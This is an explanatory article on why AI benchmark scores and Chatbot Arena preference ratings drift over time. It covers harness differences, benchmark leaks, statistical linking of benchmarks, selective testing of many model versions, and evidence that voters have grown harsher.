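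ARC Prize now publishes results from both a common harness (the same software around every model) and developers' own harnesses, because they measure different things. A common harness isolates the model, but can underrate one that its developer trained to work with other tools. A developer's own harness is closer to what customers use, but any gain over the years then combines progress in the model with progress in the harness. Artificial Analysis uses developers' own harnesses for its coding index, running GPT models in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code.

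Brand and Denain, in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, rank the sources of differences between scores for the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Prompt wording matters less for current reasoning models. One open-weight model scored between 74% and 80% on the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark with different prompts and temperatures, and chance could account for that spread because the benchmark has only 198 questions. The gap could be larger in 2024, when Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to different settings.

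For open-weight models, Brand and Denain found that the company hosting the model had the biggest effect on scores. Some hosts cut answers off early or refused requests when busy. At one host, the effort setting never reached the model, so it scored the same at low, medium and high effort. These problems were worst for new models, which makes it harder to publish reliable results in launch week. A model may then seem to improve over the following months only because its hosts have fixed their software.

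Closed models have such problems too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 problems ran into network errors and were mostly counted as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, and several more correct answers would not have brought it close to today's scores. But the errors could matter in a comparison with another model of the time, because each problem was worth about two percentage points.

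### The price of keeping questions secret, fresh or fixed

An evaluator can prevent leaks by keeping its questions private. Scale holds 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups and another 858 that it reserves for later analysis. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the start-ups' tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale considers the lower scores a more realistic measure of how models handle unfamiliar code. The gap could mean that the public tasks had leaked, but private company code may simply be harder to work on.

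Keeping test problems secret also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI began its full audit only after OpenAI, which has access to most of the problems because it funded them, noticed more errors than expected. That access could inflate the scores of OpenAI's models if problems leaked into their training, and Epoch AI can check for this because it withholds some problems from OpenAI. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, although with so few problems only a large leak would be visible.

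An evaluator also has to send its private questions to another company's computers whenever it tests a hosted model. To protect the FrontierMath questions, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through the American host Fireworks instead of the developer's own service. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used only a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers, which made the score less precise.

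LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, so that new ones appear after the models being tested have finished training. But a new batch may be easier or harder than the last. If one model scores 70% on the spring questions and its successor scores 65% on the autumn questions, the successor might be worse or the autumn questions might be harder. The evaluator can find out by giving the old model the autumn questions as well.

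Rerunning old models also makes scores comparable again after a change of harness or a correction, but it is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels in each of two harnesses, cost about $359,000. Evaluators therefore tend to rerun only the most important models. In February 2026 Epoch AI replaced its harness for SWE-bench Verified and raised the token limits, which improved scores significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the company re-evaluated key models and removed all results obtained with the old version from its default graph, which made the graph consistent but shortened its history.

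Saved answers make some reruns unnecessary. Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other had a mistake in the question itself, so Epoch AI had to run models again on the corrected version. To limit the work, it reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

### Linking tests through shared models

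Statistical linking can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Schools use the method, called item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

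where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Turning the formula around gives the distance between model and benchmark from a score p:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models.

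| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | not run |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% |
| 2026 model | not run | 73% |

The 2023 model's capability equals the difficulty of the old test. The 2024 model is 20 points above the old test (ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1 ≈ 20) and 10 points below the new one, so the new test is 30 points harder. The 2026 model is 10 points above the new test, which puts it 40 points above the 2023 model. It should score about 98% on the old test, so that test alone would have shown little of its lead over a model that scored 95%.

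The comparison in this example depends on the 2024 model. If a better harness had raised its score on the new test from 27% to 38%, the new test would seem only 25 points harder than the old one, and the estimated progress from 2023 to 2026 would shrink from 40 points to 35. Scores near the ceiling are especially unreliable for linking tests. A rise from 50% to 53% corresponds to 1.2 points of capability, but a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 9.5. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

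The real index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so the link between benchmarks does not depend on any single model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which was enough because many models had taken several of the same tests. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. The public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

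The slope also explains why some tests stop being useful so quickly. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, but about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. At that pace, frontier models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in less than a year and on WeirdML in more than two. WeirdML lasts longer because its scores rise more slowly, which also makes it worse at separating two similar models.

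Linking does not remove the faults of the underlying tests. If a benchmark leaks, the capability estimates for models trained on it will be too high. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimise models for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results, and it adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. It also takes each model's highest score across effort levels and hosts, which favours models with more results to choose from. If six settings were equally good and each result had a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the six scores would be almost 4 points too high on average.

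A more basic problem is that one number cannot show where a model is strong and where it is weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 overall and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations use different tests and combine them differently, so neither ranking is simply wrong.

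Such indexes agree much better with other measures when the models being compared have widely different scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the ECI of 53 models with their ratings from users' votes and found a correlation of 0.934. Because the 53 models differ so widely, the correlation can be this high even if the two measures often disagree about models with similar scores. The ECI is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but weak evidence about which of two models is more capable when their scores are two points apart.

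Artificial Analysis does not link its versions in this way. Its Intelligence Index combines the current tests into one score, so the scale changes when the company replaces tests. VentureBeat reported that the leading models scored 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 or less on version 4.0, although the models had not changed. In June 2026 the company upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August it reported that better grading alone had raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 followed in the autumn.

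Such an index can rank the models available at one time, but it can't trace a model's ability across versions. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps the totals for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and marks a model as not available if it has no published score on the new version. Epoch AI's index avoids these sudden jumps, but a model's value can still shift when new results come in, even if its own results stay the same. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 should take both values from the same edition of the index instead of copying one from an old article.

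Linking also fails when two sets of results have too little in common. Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, the internal and public data overlap too little for Anthropic's values to be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

### When the old model is gone

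Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can retest it with new questions, a better harness or more tokens. Its old scores stay on record and still reflect any mistakes in the test at the time.

A closed model that was tested on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 but is no longer available can still be compared with new models on the 31 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, provided that somebody kept its result for each problem. With only 31 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The old model can't be compared on the 12 corrected problems or retested with the larger token budget.

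A published average preserves much less information than the results for each problem. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on Tier 4 both in ChatGPT and through the API, solving six problems each time. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight different problems, so only four were solved both times. Without the individual results, nobody could have seen this or later removed a faulty problem from the score.

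Open-weight models avoid the problem of withdrawal, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it unchanged for years. Testers can therefore use them as frozen references, which are fixed models that link old tests to new ones. But a weak reference soon stops being informative. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick solves about 5% of SWE-Bench Pro and might score zero on a harder successor, which would not show how much harder the new test was. Testers need a series of references, each strong enough to get a useful score on the next test.

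Evaluators can directly compare an old closed model with a new one only while both are available. They can run both models on the same questions in the same harness and save every answer. If a company withdraws the old model before anyone has done this, later testers can estimate how it compares with newer models only from benchmark results recorded while it was available.

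## What a preference rating measures over time

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, and a model's rating depends on how often they prefer its answers to another model's. The site therefore has no fixed questions that could leak or become too easy. It began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. Its owner, Arena Intelligence Inc., makes money by selling evaluations, partly to the companies whose models it ranks.

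A model's rating on Text Arena, the site's main leaderboard, measures how its answers fare against other models' answers, so the rating can change while the model stays the same. The leaderboard is therefore not necessarily a continuous record of progress and decline, though it looks like one because it puts the first GPT-4 and the newest models of late 2026 on one scale.

### From votes to a rating

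Arena counts only votes that visitors cast before they learn the two models' names, according to its *FAQ*. The company also filters these votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that limiting repeats of the most common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and that screening out visitors who try to learn a model's name removes less than 4%.

Arena turns the remaining votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each model one number, R, and predicts the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B:

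P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer searches for the ratings that would make the actual votes most probable. If voters prefer model A to model B 78% of the time, the odds are 0.78 / 0.22, or about 3.55 to 1, and the gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(3.55), or about 220 points. The number 400 comes from chess and only sets the size of a point.

| Share of votes for the better model | Gap in points |
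|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 53% | 21 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 78% | 220 |
| 90% | 382 |

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. That lead means voters would choose Carbon's answer over Argon's about 51 times in 100.

The formula can also rate models against each other when voters never compared them directly, using opponents the models have in common. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) lists a Google model first on December 5, 2025, with 1,491 points. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 appears to have 1,286 points and the June version 1,275, based on matching the entries with the later list by company and order. From the 205-point gap between the March version and the leader, the formula predicts that voters would prefer the leader's answer 76% of the time.

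The March and June versions are the snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared in 2023. Voters preferred the March version by 11 rating points, or about 52 votes in 100. Even this small lead might not reflect a difference between the models if people voted on them in different months and asked about different things.

### How a rating moves while the model stays the same

Only the differences between ratings affect the formula's predictions. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change those predictions, so the operators have to set the overall level by convention. A model can also drop in rank just because better ones arrive. A rating of 1,491 was enough for first place in December 2025, but in November 2026 the model in 15th place had 1,493.

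A new model can even change the gap between two old ones. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, which puts A 70 points ahead. Then C joins the ranking, and B beats it in 80% of votes but A beats it in only 70%, perhaps because C is weak at the kind of task that B does best. No set of three ratings fits all of these results, so the calculated ratings are a compromise. If each pair has the same number of votes, A's lead over B shrinks from 70 points to 25, although neither model has changed and voters still prefer A to B 60% of the time.

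The mix of prompts also changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critique of the site, found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model beats its opponents in 60% of votes on English prompts and 45% on the rest. It would win 56.4% of all votes with the earlier mix and 53.5% with the later one. Its lead over those opponents would fall from 45 rating points to 24, even if its answers stayed the same.

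In May 2026 Arena changed the mix of votes in its ratings by starting to count those from a new kind of session. Since March it had been turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into anonymous battles. The prompts in these sessions were longer and harder and more often involved programming. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added two terms to the rating formula to correct for these two biases, and warned that scores would shift slightly as it added the votes from earlier months.

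Changes in the calculation can also move ratings. In July 2025 Arena started giving less weight to battles between models that appeared often, so that popular models would not dominate the result. Arena also runs a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses records of each session as well as preferences. In October 2026 it redefined that leaderboard's score for how reliably a model uses the command line, because the old version gave no credit to models that made no mistakes, and it reported that many models had moved.

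A model's rating can change even after Arena stops testing it, because the company recalculates all the ratings together. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The simulation began mostly with the first kind and then shifted to the second. When D was removed halfway through, before the tasks that suited it became common, the final ranking differed from the one with D present throughout and placed D and one other model too low.

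### Whether the votes could reveal a decline

A falling rating shows that a model has got worse only if its opponents (including any hosted models), the mix of prompts, the voters and their tastes, and the calculation all stay the same. Arena can control only the calculation. But all models face roughly the same prompts and voters in the same week, so a tester could compare a hosted model with an open-weight model that nobody has altered. If voters become stricter, both models are affected. If the hosted model's rating keeps falling relative to the open-weight model's, week after week and within each language and type of task, the most likely explanation is that the hosted model has got worse.

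Such a comparison needs many votes. Near 50%, one percentage point in the share of votes corresponds to about 7 rating points. The share from n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points. For a model with 4,393 votes, this gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, which matches LMArena's December 2025 table. Models with more votes have somewhat wider margins in the table than this formula gives, partly because of the reweighting.

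Suppose a fault reduces a model's share of votes from 50% to 47%, a drop of 21 rating points. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 4,300 votes before the fault and 4,300 after it. Text Arena's total rose from 4.72 million votes in December 2025 to 9.24 million in November 2026, or about 12,800 a day, though some of these were older votes that Arena added later. Each vote compares two models, so if 70 models appeared equally often, each would collect 4,300 votes in about 12 days. New and leading models appear more often, so they would need less time. Detecting a 10-point drop would take about 19,000 votes before the fault and 19,000 after it, and a model with an equal share would need more than seven weeks to collect each set.

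Arena collects enough votes to reveal a serious, lasting decline within two weeks, but its published ratings would barely show it because they pool all of a model's votes as if its strength had never changed. If a model already has 40,000 votes and then drops by 21 points, another 4,300 votes lower its published rating by only about 2 points, well within its margin of error of about 4. Detecting the decline would require separate ratings for the periods before and after the suspected change. Arena can calculate these. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason in its changelog. Outsiders cannot calculate separate ratings for most models because Arena publishes only part of its data.

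An earlier version of the leaderboard was better suited to spotting changes. Until December 2023 it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both models' ratings after every vote. With each vote moving a rating by at most 4 points, the rating depends mainly on the last few hundred votes, so it would follow a decline quickly. But even an unchanged model's rating would fluctuate, with a margin of about 37 points either way. Bradley–Terry ratings are much more stable because they assume a model's strength stays constant.

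Arena's operators do not guarantee that a listed model stays the same over time. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* required the providers of some endpoints to keep them unchanged for as long as the leaderboard listed them. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), do not require this. They also let the provider choose the system prompt, so the model that people vote on may behave differently from the one in the provider's own application. A fault in a product such as Claude Code would not show up in the ratings, because the site bypasses the product.

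### Style and substance

Voters can prefer an answer because it is right, or because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out. Arena separates some of these effects by adding style to the formula. In a simplified version that considers only length, the prediction becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + c × L) / 400))

where L is the difference in length between the two answers and c is the number of points that a unit of extra length is worth to voters. The computer estimates c from the votes along with the ratings. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but A writes more and therefore wins 57% of the time. Without the extra term, A leads by 49 points. With it, the computer can attribute the 49 points to length, provided that other battles show the same preference for long answers, and give both models the same rating.

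This correction can also take away points that a model deserves, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. The right amount of correction varies with the task. In August 2025 the company stopped correcting for style on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

If a provider shortens a model's answers without reducing their quality, the model's uncorrected rating may fall while its corrected rating stays the same. Anthropic's 100-word limit in Claude Code was close to such a case, though it caused a small drop in one test. A user who liked the longer answers would be worse off even if the corrected rating didn't change.

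Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how far a rating can differ from the product people get when a model is tuned for voters. In April 2025 Meta announced the model with an Arena result for a version named "Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human preferences. The Decoder reports that the version Meta released did much worse. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the released model was "further down" because it had not been tuned for the leaderboard. In November 2026 the released model ranked 260th of 427. People who tried it after reading about the Arena result might have concluded that Meta had made the model worse, when they had never had access to the version that earned the score.

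### The best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues asked how far companies could raise their ratings by testing many versions of a model on Arena before release. They combined datasets covering about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

Companies test unreleased models under code names and could then publish only the best version's score. To find these models, the researchers used a program that opened 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. It identified 64 unreleased models from ten providers, including 27 from Meta shortly before Llama 4 came out and 10 from Google. Some attributions may be wrong, because the models' answers about their maker are not always correct.

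Picking the highest-rated of 27 versions raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. The chance that all 27 ratings fall below some level is the chance that one does, raised to the 27th power. For this to be 50%, each rating must have a 97.5% chance of falling below that level, which for normally distributed errors is 1.95 standard errors above the true value. So half the time, the highest rating will be more than 1.95 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, about 2.0 standard errors, because the highest rating is occasionally far too high. With 3,000 votes per version, that is about 13 points.

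This advantage fades after release. If the winning version's rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then collects 9,000 new ones, the excess shrinks to about 3 points. The rating therefore tends to fall in the weeks after launch, just when users are deciding whether the company has quietly made the model worse.

If the versions really differ, much of the advantage from testing many of them lasts. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top scorer of 27 versions will then score about 42 points above average, and on average about 38 of those points would remain if new voters rated it. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the model's other users. A company that tested five versions of last year's model and 27 of this year's would gain about 18 points from the extra choice, even if its methods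 of building models had not improved.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

### Unequal shares of votes and data

Companies whose models appear in more battles also see more of what Arena's visitors ask. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

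This data is useful for raising scores partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena data beat Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the copy with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the copy with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, all three scored between 64.4% and 66.5%, and the copy with no Arena data did best. Training on Arena data therefore improved the model's results on Arena's kind of prompt without improving its general knowledge.

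The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones. Their absence matters for comparisons over time because old models connect the early votes to the later ones. If no old model had ever met a newer one, even indirectly, the votes would contain no information about the gap between the two groups.

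### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. It puts the share of open models at 40.9% and says the researchers left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the researchers' 8.8% figure, which it objects to, covers only fully open-source models. Adding their figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

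The operators have a stronger case about the size of the gain from testing many versions. The paper gives two figures from its simulation: about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20 versions. The first would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which disappears as new votes come in. This estimate is plausible, since the simple calculation for equally strong versions gives about 14 points. But it leaves out the lasting advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. LMArena considers that advantage a benefit, on the grounds that a good test should help companies find their best model.

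LMArena also points out that the two identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error. Chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the experiment does not show that the rating system is faulty. It still illustrates the researchers' argument, because a company that could choose between the two scores would publish the higher one, 1,069.

The operators reply to the fairness concern that any provider may test as many versions as the system can handle, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. They add that the policy had been public since March 2024. The policy published by LMSYS (2024) did allow providers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow testing several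 versions of the same model, so smaller companies could easily have missed that option before.

LMArena rejects the training result because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions instead of people's votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and a model trained to score well with the AI judge could gain more on ArenaHard than it would with voters. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data gives a model an advantage, but does not show how large the advantage is in rating points.

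The operators say the number of battles is unequal because they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and because the largest companies often have several of these models.

Since then, Arena has adopted some of the researchers' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models. Since September 2025, if it tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which warns readers that the early score may be too high. The April 2026 rules allow every provider to test several versions. If a company offers a model on Arena before its general release and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

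The company has not adopted the two proposals that would do most to limit selection. It still shares the results of anonymous tests only with the provider, and its rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions a provider can test. Leaderboard readers therefore cannot tell whether a new model's score was the best of two versions or of 27.

### Narrow leads and false votes

Very few votes can decide the order at the top of the list. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes from a set of Arena data, 0.003% of the total, moved first place from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. In both votes, the version that took first place had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on ideas for a student's programming projects.

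An unexpected loss lowers a model's rating more than an expected one. If the formula gave this version an 80% chance of winning each battle, the two losses put it 1.6 wins below expectation. With 5,000 votes on the model, that lowers its rating by about 0.2 points. The two leaders must therefore have been nearly tied, and the result does not mean that a few votes could lift a mediocre model to the top. Because gaps can be this small, Arena's tables give a range of possible ranks. In December 2025, for instance, the leader's range was first to second.

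Deliberate false votes can do more damage. Someone who can recognise a model from its answers and votes for it 100 times against equally strong opponents gives it about 50 more wins than expected. For a model with 5,000 honest votes, this raises the rating by about 7 points, as much as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026. Singh and colleagues did not study such attacks, but they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who showed that attackers can identify the anonymous models and target their votes at low cost.

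Arena limits the number of votes from one internet address and tries to block automated voting. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. This kind of filter works best against people who vote at random or always for the same model. It is less likely to catch many users who each cast a few votes against a model they recognise and believe has got worse. Those votes would lower the model's rating even if it had not got worse.

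## Whether the users' standard has moved

When people complain that a chatbot has got worse, they are comparing the answers they get with the answers they expect. The service may have declined, their standard may have risen, or both. Someone who was delighted in 2023 when a chatbot wrote a short working program may be annoyed in 2026 when it gets one detail of a large program wrong.

What people expect affects their opinion of a model even within a single session. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people did three tasks, such as drafting a job application message, with one of six GPT and Claude models. They first read a web page about the model, which for two thirds of them described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average,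 and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed during the tasks but did not close, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work. Even people who had read an accurate description thought slightly less of the model afterwards. Changes in opinion were closely related to whether the model had met expectations, and hardly at all to how well people had done the tasks.

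The experiment does not show that expectations rise over months as people get used to better models. To test that, researchers need people to judge the same models repeatedly without knowing which models they are.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena's blind votes meet these conditions, and voters can mark both answers as bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) took a public log of about 1.8 million votes and kept the 1,260,967 from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, comprising 33 dated snapshots and 73 open-weight models. They excluded 23 model names, such as claude-1, that could refer to a model that changed over time.

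Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. But the models had improved so much that a typical one from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start. To separate the voters from the models, the researchers compared each pair of models only with the same pair at other times:

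chance of "both are bad" = a level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The level reflects how good the two models are, so β measures only how votes on the same pair change over time. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share was 17.1%. For 2024 alone, which supplied 92% of the votes, the estimate was 1.91 points a month.

Most pairs of models were compared for only a few months, so the 15-month trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping periods. As a simpler check, the researchers looked at the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

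Individual voters also became harsher over time. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes in the log span at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. It rose by 2.30 points when the researchers compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart. First-time voters were harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. Having just seen a strong model did not make voters harsher in their next vote, which suggests that the standard moves slowly.

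### Absolute and relative judgements

A voter who chooses "both are bad" makes an absolute judgement by comparing the answers with their own standard, while one who chooses a winner makes a relative judgement by comparing the answers with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote in terms of the quality the voter sees in each answer, q_A and q_B, and a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable.

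- If the larger of q_A and q_B is below r, the vote is "both are bad".
- Otherwise, the voter prefers the better answer.

Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 chooses the first, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. A rising threshold should therefore turn some decisive votes into "both are bad" votes, without necessarily changing which model wins the rest.

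The votes fit this pattern. Decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month while ties hardly changed. In 2024 "both are bad" rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend and probably changed by no more than 1.9 points in either direction. If voters had simply become careless, that share would have drifted towards 50%. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?*, however, reports that the researchers think people have stopped telling better answers from worse ones. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off around December, though that figure is based on few votes.

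Harsher voters can still distort a preference rating. In their own ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. If 64% of all votes are decisive, it leads by 75 rating points. If harsher voting lowers that share to 50%, the lead falls to 58, although neither model has changed and voters still prefer the same one.

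### Removing the drift with frozen references

Of the 18 fixed models with the most votes over at least four months, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Anyone following these models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse.

The researchers used the other models as frozen references. For each of the 18 models, they set aside every pair that included it and used the remaining pairs to estimate how harsh voters were each month. They then subtracted these monthly values from the votes on the model's own pairs. If the share for a model's pairs rises by 10 points and the share for all other pairs rises by 9 over the same months, only one point might be due to the model itself. On average, this subtraction reduced the monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

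The subtraction removes anything that affects all models equally. Its success shows that the models did not decline separately, but the shared cause could be stricter voters, harder questions or a change to the website.

### Other explanations for harsher votes

The most serious alternative explanation is that users asked harder questions. In the threshold model, lowering the quality of both answers by one point has the same effect on "both are bad" votes as raising the threshold by one point. The log does not contain the prompts, so nobody can use it to check whether people judged answers to the same question more harshly.

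It does contain labels for each prompt's language, for code and mathematics, and for seven signs of difficulty, such as whether the prompt requires expert knowledge. Adjusting for these reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. For easy English prompts with a single question, the trend was 1.30. For prompts that many people had sent, it was 1.61, but with a standard error of 0.96, so there may have been no rise.

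Chen, Zheng and Zhu also estimated how strongly the unrecorded features of prompts would have to be linked to the trend to explain it away. The link would have to be 36 times as strong as that of the recorded features if a complete description of the prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, and 2.7 times as strong if it could explain 10%.

These checks depend on the labels, which may be poor. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the AI model the company had been using to label prompts recognised only 49% of those that at least two of four larger models classed as hard. If the same model labelled the 2024 log, which seems likely, the researchers' adjustment missed much of the difficulty. The labels also cannot show whether people who used to ask for a short function now ask for a whole program. Harder questions could therefore account for part of the rise.

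With its article, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with their full text and votes, which would let researchers compare votes on identical prompts. But the conversations cover only April to July 2025. Showing people the same saved answers every year would be a better test.

Changes in how companies served the models are a less likely explanation. Such changes often alter how much a model writes, and only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked kept a stable answer length. The other 32 may have been served differently, or people may have asked them different things. For pairs of stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, smaller than the main estimate but still clear. The rise was 1.41 points for pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots and 2.12 for pairs of open-weight models. Worse service could explain all these rises only if many companies had damaged their models at a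 similar rate.

Changes to the website could have affected every model at once. The researchers found 56 changes to the code of its voting page. When they measured the trend only between changes, it was 1.03 points a month, or 2.61 if they counted only the 11 largest changes. The page's design therefore does not explain the rise, but the difference between these estimates shows that the size of the rise is uncertain.

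The log identifies voters by network address. A whole office may share one address, and one person may use several over a year, so some apparent changes in a voter are changes of person, and some apparent newcomers had probably voted before. But many addresses belong to one person for months, so if changes in who was voting explained the whole rise, the rise should be weaker within single addresses, and it was slightly stronger. The rise for each pair of models can also be measured without knowing who voted.

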